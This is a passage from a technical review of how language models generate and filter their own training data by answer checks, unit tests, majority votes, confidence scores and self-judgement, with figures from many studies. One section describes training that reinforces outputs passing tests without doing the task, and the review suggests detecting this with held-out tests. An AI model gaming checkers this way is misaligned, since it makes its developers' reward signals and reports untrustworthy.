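Overlap is a rough guide even to novelty. "List three prime numbers" and "List three even numbers" share three of four words in order, which gives a similarity of 0.75, so a filter with a threshold of 0.7 would drop one of them although the answers differ. "Name a trio of primes" shares no words with the first and would pass, although it asks for the same thing. *SeDi-Instruct* (2025) reports that a threshold of 0.7 removes about half of the generated instructions, while 0.85 removes only about a fifth. *SeRL* (2025) still uses the older value of 0.7 and adds limits on length and a filter for difficulty.

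Although only about half of this data was sound, training on it raised GPT-3's score on a benchmark of unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. A model that OpenAI had trained with human annotations scored 40.8. The gain was probably so large because the original GPT-3 barely followed instructions. Wang and colleagues saw it produce irrelevant, repetitive text and fail to stop when it should. Training on wrong answers in the right format can correct these faults, but it is much less likely to make a model's answers correct.

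### Verifiable rewards today

The main descendant of these methods is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In its usual form, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes it, each task comes with a reference answer or a set of tests, and a fixed rule assigns a reward by checking the model's answer against these. Reinforcement learning keeps sampling from the latest version of the model, whereas ReST-EM collects a large batch from one version before training on it.

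The checkers differ in how much of the output they examine. An answer check looks only at the final result. Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. A proof checker such as Lean goes through every step of a formal proof and rejects the proof if any step fails to follow, even if the conclusion is true. But someone has to translate the problem into the checker's language first, and if the translation is wrong, the model can produce a valid proof of a different theorem from the one intended.

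The recent *ReST-RL* (2025) uses filtering to choose starting points for reinforcement learning rather than text to imitate. Each round samples solutions from the current model and uses their rewards to select prompts and partial solutions. The model then writes new continuations from these, and GRPO updates it on the reward. The filter is meant to select starting points from which some attempts succeed and others fail, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group with identical rewards.

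All of this depends on having a checker. Tayal and colleagues note that feedback from tools is available only in fields with a verifiable standard, and that running the tools adds cost and delay. A checker can also be wrong in several ways.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An answer check accepts lucky guesses. Suppose a model reasons soundly in 40% of its attempts, always getting those right, and guesses at random in the rest. With five options, 100 attempts yield 40 correct answers from sound reasoning and 12 from guessing, so 23% of the kept rationales are unsound. That share rises to 43% with two options and falls to 1.5% if a guess has only a 1% chance of being right.

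Zelikman and colleagues found that STaR could accept bad rationales when the model guessed the right answer. On CommonsenseQA, random guessing gives 20% accuracy, and simple word associations raise that to about 30%. Some accepted rationales merely asserted that the answer must have a certain property and that the chosen option had it, without saying why. The researchers called filtering out bad reasoning an open problem for tasks where guessing often succeeds, such as yes-or-no questions.

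Guessing cannot explain every correct answer reached through faulty reasoning, however. The mathematicians who reviewed accepted solutions for Rao and colleagues found many with faulty reasoning, on problems where a random guess would rarely succeed. A model can also reach the correct answer by making two errors that cancel, or by seeing a pattern in a few cases and assuming that it holds in general.

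Hints make this problem worse. A model that has seen the answer can end with it regardless of its reasoning, so the check in STaR's third step filters out very little. Singh and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that hints produced substantially more solutions with right answers and wrong reasoning, and ReST-EM does not use them.

The evidence on random sampling is less consistent. Zelikman and colleagues report that sampling rationales from GPT-J at a higher temperature (0.5 or 0.7), which makes them more random, let in more bad reasoning and consistently produced worse models. Singh and colleagues sampled from PaLM 2 at 0.7 and got good results. GPT-J was a much weaker model, so more of its varied rationales were probably nonsense, but that is a guess.

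One remedy is to ask more of each rationale. Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak (2024), in *Self-Training Meets Consistency*, worked with multiple-choice questions and tested whether a rationale also supports the right verdict on every option:

1. The model writes 16 rationales for a question, and an answer based on each.
2. For each option, a follow-up question asks whether that option is correct. The model answers with the rationale in front of it.
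3. The filter keeps a rationale if it led to the right answer and to enough right verdicts on the follow-up questions.
4. After fine-tuning on these, the model trains on pairs of rationales to prefer the better one of each pair.

The reference answer determines the correct response to every follow-up question, so no new labels are needed. On three benchmarks and two models, the extra filter in step 3 raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.7 points over checking the answer alone, even though it left less training data. Adding step 4 brought Llama 3 8B's total gain on ReClor, a set of logical reasoning questions, to 5.1 points (from 64.4% to 69.5%). GPT-4o also rated the reasoning as more robust, at 2.95 against 2.66.

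These gains are modest. A poor rationale can pass the test because a model that already knows the answer can ignore the rationale and still get the follow-up questions right. Even a rationale that argues consistently for one wrong option out of five gets three verdicts right, because it correctly rejects the other three wrong options. On CommonsenseQA, about 60% of the rationales with wrong answers scored exactly three, but three was still the best threshold because stricter ones discarded too much. On ReClor, Llama trained to output the right option without any reasoning scored 77.4%, well above any of the self-training methods.

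Filtering by answers can still improve the reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues took questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after STaR, and asked 20 people to rank the rationales. The raters were 30% more likely to rank the later rationale higher. Sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does, so filtering by answers alone favours sound reasoning on average.

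### Right answers in an unexpected form

Matching rules can also reject correct answers that are written differently from the reference. A rule that compares text will reject "0.5" if the reference is "1/2", and AutoAct's perfect-F1 rule rejects "Paris, France" if the reference is "Paris". Programmers can add rules for fractions, units and so on, but it is hard to anticipate every form.

The harm from rejecting correct answers depends on the pattern of the rejections. If the rule accepts 1/2 but not 0.5, a model that sometimes writes each will learn to write 1/2, which is harmless. If the model always writes 0.5, every candidate fails and the problem drops out of training. The damage is greatest when the rule accepts one valid approach but not another and the training algorithm penalizes rejected candidates.

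The usual response is to have a model decide whether two answers are equivalent. Model-based checkers also make errors, as the figures from Gupta and Joshi's survey showed.

Those figures suggest how to combine a rule with a model. Take an illustrative rule that accepts 85% of right answers and no wrong ones, on prompts where 40% of candidates are right. Now give everything that the rule rejects to either the lenient language-model verifier or the strict reward model from that survey for a second opinion, and assume that its error rates stay the same on those cases:

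| Second opinion | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 0% | 100% |
| Language-model verifier | 98% | 33.6% | 66% |
| Reward model | 94% | 2% | 97% |

As a second check on rejected answers, the lenient verifier recovers nearly all the correct ones but accepts so many wrong ones that it ruins the data. The strict reward model recovers more than half of the correct answers and accepts few wrong ones, although it rejects far more correct answers than the lenient verifier when used alone. A low false acceptance rate is therefore what matters in a second check. The true figures would probably be less favourable, because oddly written answers are harder to judge than ordinary ones.

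Tests can also reject correct work. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix problems in real software projects, tests decide whether each fix worked. According to Epoch AI's "SWE-bench Verified" (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, partly because many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. The benchmark is used for evaluation rather than training, so the faulty tests only lowered models' scores. But developers often build training tasks in the same way, from a project's existing tests, and a test that accepts only one particular fix would then train a model against other correct ones.

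### Tests that pass without a solution

Tests cover only some of the inputs that a program may receive. If a program fails on 10% of inputs, five randomly chosen tests will expose the fault 41% of the time, and 30 tests will expose it 96% of the time. A program that fails on one input in 10,000 will almost always pass even 30 tests.

Accidental false passes occur at a roughly constant rate, and more tests reduce them. Training creates a worse problem because it reinforces whatever passes. If the model happens to produce an output that passes the tests without doing the task, it will produce more like it in the next round. The checker's false acceptance rate then rises during training, even though the checker hasn't changed. A rate measured beforehand, on the original model's ordinary mistakes, can be far too low by the end.

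The problem will not show in the reward curve, which counts every pass as a success. Yang, Fu and colleagues recommend measuring the quality of the feedback separately from the ability of the model. In practice, that means keeping some tests out of training and reading a sample of the accepted outputs. A growing gap between the pass rates in training and on the reserved tests is an ambiguous warning. The drop that Singh and colleagues saw on APPS fits this pattern, but ordinary overfitting explains it equally well.

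More thorough tests and regular audits reduce errors in the metrics, and proof checkers come closest to eliminating them. But most software has no formal specification, so the tests are the only definition of success available in training.

### Reward models and their raters' tastes

When there is no reference answer or test to check outputs against, developers can train a reward model on human judgements, as ReST does. Yang, Fu and colleagues describe this as turning judgements of individual outputs into a reusable evaluator. The evaluator then applies the raters' preferences to every output it scores.

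STaR's human evaluation suggests how far raters' preferences can diverge from quality. Raters were 74% more likely to prefer rationales from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to those people had written for the same questions. Zelikman and colleagues think this reflects the difficulty of getting good explanations from paid participants, rather than the model's ability to reason as well as a person. A reward model trained on those rankings would still have learned to score rationales in GPT-J's style above human-written ones.

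Raters also disagree. In the Self-Talk study, two people judged each conversation, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of about 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A reward model has to average over such differences, so its scores may not match any single rater's view.

Whether taste counts as an error depends on the task. People's preferences are more or less the goal when a filter judges the tone of a reply, but they are a distraction when it judges a mathematics problem, which is a good reason to use a correctness check wherever one exists. Where none exists, developers can collect new judgements on the current model's outputs during training, so that the reward model extrapolates less far from its own training examples. This requires some of the human labour that self-improvement was meant to save. The harm from the remaining errors depends on the direction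 in which they push the model as well as their number.

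## Filtering by agreement and confidence

The simplest internal signals are how often several samples reach the same answer and the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it generated. Neither requires prompting the model to judge its work. Both measure how strongly the model favours an output, so they work only to the extent that the outputs it favours are right.

### Voting among samples

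Agreement filters grew out of self-consistency, a method for answering questions rather than for training. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 solutions to each question and returned the most frequent final answer. They expected correct answers to be the most frequent because different lines of sound reasoning lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones.

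On GSM8K, Google's PaLM-540B got 56.5% of the problems right with a single solution and 74.4% by taking a vote among several. The much weaker UL2 improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%. A vote returns the right answer only if that answer is the most common one, which is rare for a weak model.

Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, turned the vote into a training filter, which Tao and colleagues list as LMSI:

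1. PaLM-540B writes 32 solutions to each training question, without access to the reference answers.
2. The most frequent final answer becomes the pseudo-label.
3. The filter keeps every solution that ends in that answer, however small its share of the vote.
4. A program puts each kept solution into four formats, with and without worked examples in the prompt and with and without the reasoning in the output.
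5. The model trains on all of them.

Accuracy rose on all six benchmarks, which cover arithmetic, numerical reading comprehension, science questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another:

| Benchmark | One solution, before | One solution, after | Vote, before | Vote, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.5% | 73.5% | 74.4% | 82.1% |
| DROP | 70.6% | 76.2% | 78.2% | 83.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 85.2% | 88.3% | 88.7% | 89.8% |
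| OpenBookQA | 86.4% | 93.0% | 90.0% | 94.4% |
| ANLI-A2 | 58.9% | 65.3% | 64.5% | 66.5% |
| ANLI-A3 | 60.6% | 67.3% | 63.4% | 67.9% |

After training, a single solution was about as accurate as a vote over dozens of solutions had been before. A model trained on questions from all six benchmarks also improved on six others, by 1 to 10 points. Training on the reasoning as well as the answers helped. When Huang and colleagues used only the formats without reasoning, single-solution accuracy on GSM8K reached 61.6% instead of 73.5%.

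This filter has no threshold, but answers with fewer votes add fewer solutions to the training data. An answer with 30 of the 32 votes supplies 30 solutions, and one with 10 votes supplies 10. Huang and colleagues found that answers with a larger share of the vote were more often right, so wrong pseudo-labels tended to add fewer examples.

GRPO removes this protection. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) shows that if a share f of the candidates give the majority answer, GRPO gives each of them a weight of √((1 − f)/f). The weight is 0.33 when 90% agree and 2 when only 20% do. The weaker vote has more total influence, even though fewer candidates contribute to it. The paper proposes rewarding the majority answer only when it has a large share and a clear lead over the others.

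### When the wrong answers agree

Requiring a large share can backfire. Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each, and gets each of them right four times:

| Question | Right samples | Wrong samples | Majority answer | Share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2, 2 and 2 on three different answers | Right | 40% |
| B | 4 | 5 on one answer, 1 on another | Wrong | 50% |

A plain vote keeps the four right samples from A and five wrong ones from B. Its precision is 44%, barely above the unfiltered samples' 40%. A filter that requires at least half the votes discards question A and keeps only the five wrong samples from B.

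The vote works on question A because the right answers match and the wrong ones differ. Right answers to a mathematics problem nearly always match, provided that the program treats 1/2 and 0.5 as the same. But wrong answers can match too, because all the samples come from one model and can share its systematic errors. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Simplify, Agree, Distill*, show a real problem on which Qwen3-4B made the same mistake in six of eight attempts. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a small Qwen model trained on its own votes until it answered almost every question with 1.

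The vote keeps all the right candidates and no wrong ones on question A, but on question B it keeps five-sixths of the wrong candidates and none of the right ones. A voting filter's error rates a and b, averaged over questions, can therefore look acceptable even when the filter trains the model toward wrong answers on some questions.

Requiring a clear lead helps in this example. The majority leads by 20 points on A and by 10 on B, so a filter that requires a 15-point lead would keep A and drop B. It would not remove the Qwen3-4B error, where the wrong answer led by at least 50 points.

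Taking more samples makes the vote more likely to be right on A but more likely to be wrong on B. If the shares in the table are the model's true probabilities, the right answer to A wins outright in about 54% of ten-sample votes and 99% of hundred-sample votes. On B, the shared error wins about 56% of ten-sample votes and 84% of hundred-sample votes, and it almost always wins with a thousand samples.

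*Label-free steering* (2026) gives a general bound for questions like A, where the right answer is the model's most likely one. Let K be the number of possible answers, G the number of samples, and Δ the gap in probability between the right answer and the most likely wrong one. Then

chance that the vote fails ≤ (K − 1) × exp(−GΔ²/2)

The bound shrinks exponentially as samples are added, but halving the gap quadruples the number of samples needed for the same guarantee.

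Questions like B have no such remedy. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the error of a vote into sampling noise, which more samples reduce, and bias, which more samples cannot remove because the model's most likely answer is wrong.

Longer problems have more steps where this kind of bias can occur. Chen, Xiao and colleagues analyse a simplified problem with independent steps, where two attempts reach the same final answer only if they agree at every step. They assume that the model is more likely to get each step right than wrong. If the model instead usually makes the same mistake at even one step, the most likely final answer is wrong. If 1% of steps are like this, a vote fails on about 10% of ten-step problems and 33% of forty-step problems, even with unlimited samples. Occasional random errors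 at the other steps reduce agreement but don't change which answer is most likely.

### How often the majority is wrong

Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, report that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty. Their accuracy figures for Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B on three sets of competition problems, from easiest to hardest, show how steep the rise can be:

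| Benchmark | One sample right | Majority of 16 right | Majority of 16 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 32.7% | 65.0% | 35.0% |
| AMC | 28.6% | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 7.7% | 19.2% | 80.8% |

Voting improves accuracy on all three benchmarks, and on AIME it makes the answers two and a half times as accurate. But four out of five majority answers on AIME would still be wrong as training labels. This model is small, and a stronger one would make fewer errors on the same problems, but its error rate would presumably rise in a similar way on problems that are hard for it.

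Chen, Xiao and colleagues ran a newer model, Qwen3-4B, on a much larger set of 29,434 mathematics problems. It attempted each problem eight times, without the long private reasoning that it can write before answering. On 91% of the problems, at least four attempts gave the same answer, and that answer was right 87% of the time. But of the 9,218 problems where no more than six attempts agreed, only 72% had at least four attempts with the same answer, and that answer was right only 69% of the time.

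These figures imply that the majority was right about 93% of the time when seven or eight attempts agreed. Raising the threshold from four votes to seven would therefore cut the share of wrong labels from 13% to about 7%, but it would also remove a quarter of the labelled problems. Strict thresholds help this model on average, though question B is the exception. However, the filter discards the problems from which the model has most to learn.

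### Making agreement more informative

Several methods test for agreement under conditions where a shared error is less likely to survive. Co-Reward, which He and colleagues include in their classification, takes a majority vote on the original question and another on a rephrased version. A candidate earns one point for each majority it matches.

Suppose a misleading phrase caused the five wrong samples on question B, and the reworded question leads most samples to the right answer. The right and wrong candidates then earn one point each, and a filter that requires two points discards them all. This prevents a wrong label but leaves the question without a label. If the model uses a wrong formula, rewording the question probably won't correct the error. Rewording can also change the question's meaning, in which case the two votes can't be compared.

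Plain voting fails on programs, because two correct programs rarely have identical text. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, compare what programs do instead:

1. The model writes many programs for a problem.
2. It also writes many tests, each consisting of an input and an expected output.
3. The system runs every program on every test.
4. It groups programs that pass exactly the same tests.
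5. It scores each group by multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests they pass, and picks a program from the group with the highest score.

In the paper's example, the task is to return the square of a number. Two programs pass the same three tests, which gives them a score of 6. Another program passes four tests, but no other program passes the same four, so it scores 4. The pair ranks higher although each of its programs passes fewer tests. Counting both programs and tests therefore guards against a lone program that happens to pass a batch of bad tests, and against a common program that fails most tests.

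CodeT raised the accuracy of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, from 47.0% to 65.8%. Choosing a program from the largest group with the same outputs, without using the tests' expected outputs, gave 55.1%, so the expected outputs contributed more than half of the gain. On the much harder CodeContests, accuracy rose only from 0.7% to 2.1%.

CodeT selects one program to return, but a training filter could keep the whole winning group. CodeT relies on a version of the scatter assumption. Chen, Zhang and colleagues assume that the model samples programs and tests independently, and that wrong programs rarely behave alike. Both assumptions fail when the programs and tests share a misreading of the problem.

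*Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses the same cross-check to remove invalid tests rather than to choose a program. The model writes a set of tests and a set of programs, and the system discards the tests that the check marks as invalid. A later filter could use the remaining tests.

Another approach is to vote on easier problems. In the method of Chen, Xiao and colleagues, the model takes a problem that is hard for it and writes simpler related ones, such as special cases. It keeps those on which at least six of eight attempts agree. One copy of the model is given these problems with their worked solutions. A second copy attempts the hard problem without them and trains to match the probabilities that the first copy gives to each token of that attempt.

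Average agreement was 77% on the easier problems before filtering and 54% on the hard ones, but the hard ones were chosen for their low agreement. Without private reasoning, Qwen3-4B's average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose by 13.2 points. A similar method that showed the first copy a majority-vote solution to the original problem raised the score by 8.5 points. So the training method probably accounts for much of the gain, but moving the vote to easier problems seems to help too.

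### Measuring confidence

Confidence filters use the token probabilities directly. Suppose an output has n tokens, y₁ to yₙ, and the model's vocabulary has V tokens. Write pₜ(v) for the probability that the model gives to token v at position t. Three common measures are:

- sequence probability = p₁(y₁) × p₂(y₂) × … × pₙ(yₙ)
- token entropy = −(1/n) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v)
- self-certainty = −(1/(nV)) Σₜ Σᵥ log(V × pₜ(v))

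Sequence probability is high when the model was likely to write that exact text. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability at each position, regardless of which token it samples, and filtering favors outputs where it is low. Self-certainty measures how far each distribution is from uniform. It weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so it depends heavily on how little probability the model gives to unlikely tokens.

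Entropy and self-certainty can rank the confidence of two predictions differently. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens. In the first prediction, the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and splits the rest evenly among the other three. In the second, it gives two tokens 0.5 and 0.48, and the other two 0.01 each. The first prediction is more confident by entropy, which is lower (0.43 against 0.79). The second is slightly more confident by self-certainty, which is higher (1.27 against 1.19), because its two least likely tokens have lower probabilities than any token in the first, even though the model is nearly undecided between the other two.

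Raw sequence probability favours short outputs because every additional token multiplies the score by a number no greater than 1. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 50-token solution has a sequence probability of about 0.005, and a 100-token solution has one about 194 times smaller. The filter would rank the shorter solution higher, although the model gave every token in both the same probability. For the same reason, it might rank an abrupt guess above a careful derivation.

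The usual correction is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which removes the automatic penalty for length. Wang, Wei and colleagues tested raw and corrected probabilities as weights in a vote on GSM8K. A plain count of the answers gave 74.4% accuracy, compared with 59.9% when votes were weighted by raw probabilities and 74.1% when they were weighted by corrected ones. The corrected weights did not improve on the plain count because PaLM gave nearly the same corrected probability to all its solutions, right or wrong.

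Averaging can also introduce the opposite bias, towards longer responses. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, found this bias in several averaged measures, including entropy, on responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The length-corrected probability also favoured responses that never reached an answer, often because the model had started to repeat itself. Repeated text is easy to predict, so the model assigns it high probability. Self-certainty showed little relation to length and gave such responses low scores.

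### Votes compared with confidence scores

When questions have a clear final answer, voting identifies correct solutions better than confidence does. On MATH, Kang and colleagues sampled 64 solutions per problem and compared ways of choosing one. Taking the first readable answer gave 49.1% accuracy, choosing the solution with the highest self-certainty gave 56.7%, and a majority vote gave 63.4%. A vote among only eight samples gave 58.6%, which also beat self-certainty with 64. Correct solutions had higher self-certainty on average, but their scores overlapped with those of incorrect solutions, and choosing the top score out of 64 also favours unusually confident mistakes.

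Kang and colleagues combined agreement and confidence by ranking the solutions by self-certainty and giving higher-ranked ones more votes, which raised accuracy slightly, to 64.1%. The best strength of this weighting varied with the number of samples, so a new task might gain less. Choosing the answer whose solutions had the highest average self-certainty gave only 32.9%, worse than a single attempt. An average ignores how many solutions support an answer, so an answer from one very confident solution can be chosen over an answer that 40 solutions agree on.

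Confidence scores are more useful when outputs have no short answer to compare. Kang and colleagues found that self-certainty improved the choice of programs on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, even though none of the programs were run. Confidence can be measured for any text, but an essay has many good ways to continue at almost every word, so low confidence there may reflect freedom of wording rather than error. Voting can also work for some free-form tasks if a program can sort the outputs by meaning. EMPO, another method in He and colleagues' classification, groups outputs this way and rewards each one according to its group's share of the samples.

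Filtering by confidence also takes less computation than filtering by agreement, since the model computes the probabilities anyway and the filter can score a single output. Liao and colleagues used about 61,000 tokens per question to vote among 16 samples, compared with 1,630 for one answer. The difference is smaller in a training loop, because methods such as GRPO already sample a group of candidates for each prompt. CodeT takes more computation because it needs tests as well as programs. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) allowed it up to 500 tests per problem on an extended version of HumanEval, but only 100 on LiveCodeBench, where longer problems made generating tests too computationally demanding.

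Voting on answers, like checking them against a reference, does not test the reasoning behind them. Confidence scores can separate a sound solution from one that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, but only if the model was less confident while writing the faulty one.

The advantage of voting is much less clear once the model trains on these signals. Chen, Xiao and colleagues compare TTRL, a reinforcement learning method that rewards agreement with the majority, with RENT and Intuitor, which reward confidence. For two Qwen3 models, with and without private reasoning, the three methods changed the average score on five mathematics benchmarks by −0.6 to +1.5 points, and neither type of reward was consistently better. GRPO with reference answers gained 0.8 to 4.9 points. The scores use the best saved version of each model for each benchmark, which tends to inflate small gains,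 so the true effect of the three methods may be close to zero.

Liao and colleagues report far larger gains from TTRL, which raised Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B from 32.7% to 73.0% on MATH-500. But they trained the model on the benchmark's own questions, without the answers, and limited each output to 2,560 tokens. The Qwen3 models learned from separate problems and could write up to 38,912 tokens in the tests. Some of the larger gain may therefore come from the model learning to finish within the limit and format its answer as expected, as in the first-round improvements Song and colleagues observed.

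## Asking the model to judge its own answers

After a model writes an answer, we can prompt the model to judge whether the answer is right. This requires only one output, whereas voting requires several, and it can catch mistakes the model made with high confidence. But the same parameters produce both the answer and the judgment, so it isn't obvious why the judgment should add information.

The usual explanation is that checking an answer takes less work than finding one. Finding two factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that 83 × 97 is 8,051 takes only one multiplication. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that any checker can also be used to generate answers, by proposing candidates and testing each one, so the difference is in how much work the search takes. Whether a fast method could always avoid that search is the P versus NP question in computer science. *Peer-Predictive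 Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies similar reasoning to long solutions. The writer has to find a complete chain of valid steps, while the judge only has to confirm that each proposed step follows.

Some tasks, such as summing a long column of figures, involve no search. The obvious way to check the sum is to add the figures again, and a judge that does this is little more than an extra sample. Suppose the judge solves the problem again and accepts a candidate if the two answers match. If the model gets the problem right 20% of the time, the judge rejects 80% of the right candidates. If one particular mistake appears in 30% of attempts, the judge accepts that mistake more often than the right answer, so it fails in the same way as a vote.

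Judging an answer can be harder than producing one. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) discusses a study in which language models were better at writing the expected results for software tests than at deciding which expected results were correct. The models were judging code from an outside source, which is a different task from checking a solution to a stated problem.

### Forms of the question

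Song and colleagues tested three common forms. The quickest asks the model to label a solution "Correct" or "Incorrect" and uses the probabilities of those two words, without letting the model reason first:

score = P("Correct") / (P("Correct") + P("Incorrect"))

If the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.75.

In the second form, the model writes a short justification, then gives either a score from 1 to 10 or a plain verdict. The prompt defines 1 as a wrong answer and 10 as a right answer with a sound derivation. The models gave 10 more often than any other score, which suggests they overrated their answers.

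The third form is a knockout tournament. The model compares candidates in pairs, and the preferred one from each pair goes through to the next round. Let p be the share of right candidates, and c the chance that the judge prefers the right one when a pair contains one of each. After one round the share is

p² + 2p(1 − p)c

If 40% of the candidates are correct at the start and the judge picks a correct answer over a wrong one 70% of the time, the share of correct candidates rises to 50% after one round and 85% after five, assuming the judge's accuracy stays the same. In practice the later rounds added less. Wrong candidates that survive several comparisons tend to be the ones whose errors the judge misses, so its accuracy falls as the tournament goes on.

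Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, had the model work backwards from its answer instead:

1. The model writes five candidate answers to a problem.
2. It rewrites the question and each candidate answer as a statement.
3. A program hides a number in the original problem, and the model works out the hidden number from the statement and the remaining facts.
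4. The model repeats this check ten times per candidate, and the candidate that most often leads back to the hidden numbers wins.

For example, suppose Jackie has 10 apples, Adam has 8, and the question is how many more Jackie has. If the candidate answer is 2, the model can recover the 10 when it is hidden, using "Adam has 8" and "Jackie has 2 more than Adam". A candidate answer of 18 leads to 26, which doesn't match. For questions without numbers, the model judges whether the candidate answer, written as a statement, and the facts are true together.

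When a model checks its answer by using it to recover a number hidden from the problem, the recovered number can be compared exactly with the original. But the model interprets the problem and does the arithmetic in both directions, so it can repeat a mistake. Given the numbers 10 and 8, if it takes "how many more" to mean the total, it answers 18, and the same misreading takes it from 18 back to the hidden 10. Some hidden numbers also can't be recovered from the answer, such as Friday's working hours in a question about weekend pay. *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification* (2023) notes that the model can also make mistakes when rewriting the question for this check, and replaces the rewriting with a fixed template.

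Working backwards raised the accuracy of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 on GSM8K from 60.8% to 65.1%. The weaker code-davinci-001 improved only from 13.8% to 13.9%, and some smaller models got worse. Majority voting among code-davinci-002's samples already gave 78.0%, and using the check to choose between the top two answers added only 0.3 points. Weng and colleagues used the check to select answers, but a training filter could use the same count.

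### Self-Rewarding Language Models

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known early system to train on such judgements. Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of judging responses. The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored each one from 0 to 5, averaging three judgements. The best and worst responses formed a pair, and training raised the probability of the best relative to the worst. The loop still used outside information, because Yuan and colleagues had kept only judging examples that agreed with human rankings.

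After two rounds of this training, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, as judged by GPT-4. Its responses also more than doubled in length, which may account for part of the rise. The model's agreement with human rankings of pairs of responses rose from 78.7% to 81.7%. It improved little in mathematics, and its GSM8K score fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) later tried to address this weakness by having the model judge individual steps of a solution.

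Training on the good responses alone did not help, but training on pairs of better and worse responses did. The wording of the judging prompt also strongly affected the model's accuracy as a judge. Before any training on judgements, the model agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time when asked to award points for separate qualities, but only 26.6% when asked to choose among five descriptions of overall quality.

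### What one round of judging gains

Song and colleagues measured the generation-verification gap for one round of judging, before any training. They used base models, which had no further training in following instructions, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 solutions per problem and judged each solution once. These are some of the results on GSM8K, in percentage points except for the accuracy and relative gap:

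| Model | Accuracy before filtering | Gap, top fifth by P("Correct") | Gap, score of 8 or more | Gap, five-round tournament | Relative gap, score of 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | 11.3% | −1.4 | 0.0 | +0.4 | −0.1% |
| Qwen-1.5 4B | 50.2% | +4.6 | +2.1 | +2.1 | 6.9% |
| Qwen-1.5 7B | 53.2% | +7.4 | +1.8 | +3.6 | 5.5% |
| Qwen-1.5 14B | 63.9% | −5.6 | +1.7 | +3.2 | 8.0% |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 74.6% | +4.8 | +2.5 | +6.4 | 15.0% |
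| Qwen-2 0.5B | 26.2% | +3.4 | +0.6 | +0.3 | 1.6% |
| Qwen-2 72B | 81.7% | +2.4 | +2.1 | +2.2 | 14.3% |

The gains are modest, and all fall far short of the 33 points that the illustrative fair judge gains at 40% accuracy. This is partly because filtering cannot help when all 128 solutions to a problem are right or all are wrong.

Song and colleagues conclude that small models cannot improve themselves, because their gaps are zero or negative with nearly every form of judging. The paper's figures support this for Qwen-1.5 0.5B, but less clearly for Qwen-2 0.5B, which gained 3.4 points with the one-word check. The one-word check was also the least stable, with the largest gain in the table for the 7B model and the largest loss for the 14B model from the same family. The reasoned checks produced smaller but reliable gains in all the medium and large models.

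The relative gap from reasoned scores grew roughly linearly with the logarithm of pre-training compute, with exceptions such as the dip between the 4B and 7B models. This growth is not enough to conclude that larger models are better judges, because the relative gap can rise with accuracy alone, as the fair judge's did. Better evidence comes from a test in which Song and colleagues kept the generator fixed and found that the gap grew with the size of the judge. When they kept the judge fixed and used a stronger generator, the gap shrank, which they attribute to the stronger generator's errors being harder to detect. In self-judgement both roles improve together, so the two effects partly cancel.

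The forms of judging often disagreed about the same solution, so Song and colleagues tried keeping only solutions that passed several checks. For Qwen-2 72B, three checks had gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points when used alone, and requiring all three gave 3.7. For the 7B model, the best single check gave 4.7 points and all three gave 5.5. The odds formula predicts this improvement when the checks make partly independent errors. But adding checks can also do harm, as with Llama-3.1 8B, which gained 4.3 points with the one-word check and only 3.0 with all three.

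### Puzzles and facts

Song and colleagues tested self-judgement on 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, which should suit it because solving a grid takes search, while checking one takes a few simple comparisons. Filtering raised Qwen-2 72B's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8% but did nothing for Qwen-2 7B, which started at 2.1%. Llama-3.1 70B gained 5.5 points and Qwen-1.5 72B gained 1.2, while Llama-3 70B lost 0.8. Even an easy check helps only if the model can carry it out, and Song and colleagues suggest that smaller models could check arithmetic because their training text included examples of such checking, but far fewer for Sudoku.

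On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, no model gained even 1 point, though the largest answered over 40% correctly. Song and colleagues had expected this, because a model that lacks a fact when it writes an answer, such as who won a match, still lacks it when it checks that answer. They tested only the one-word check on this dataset, so a reasoned check might have done a little better.

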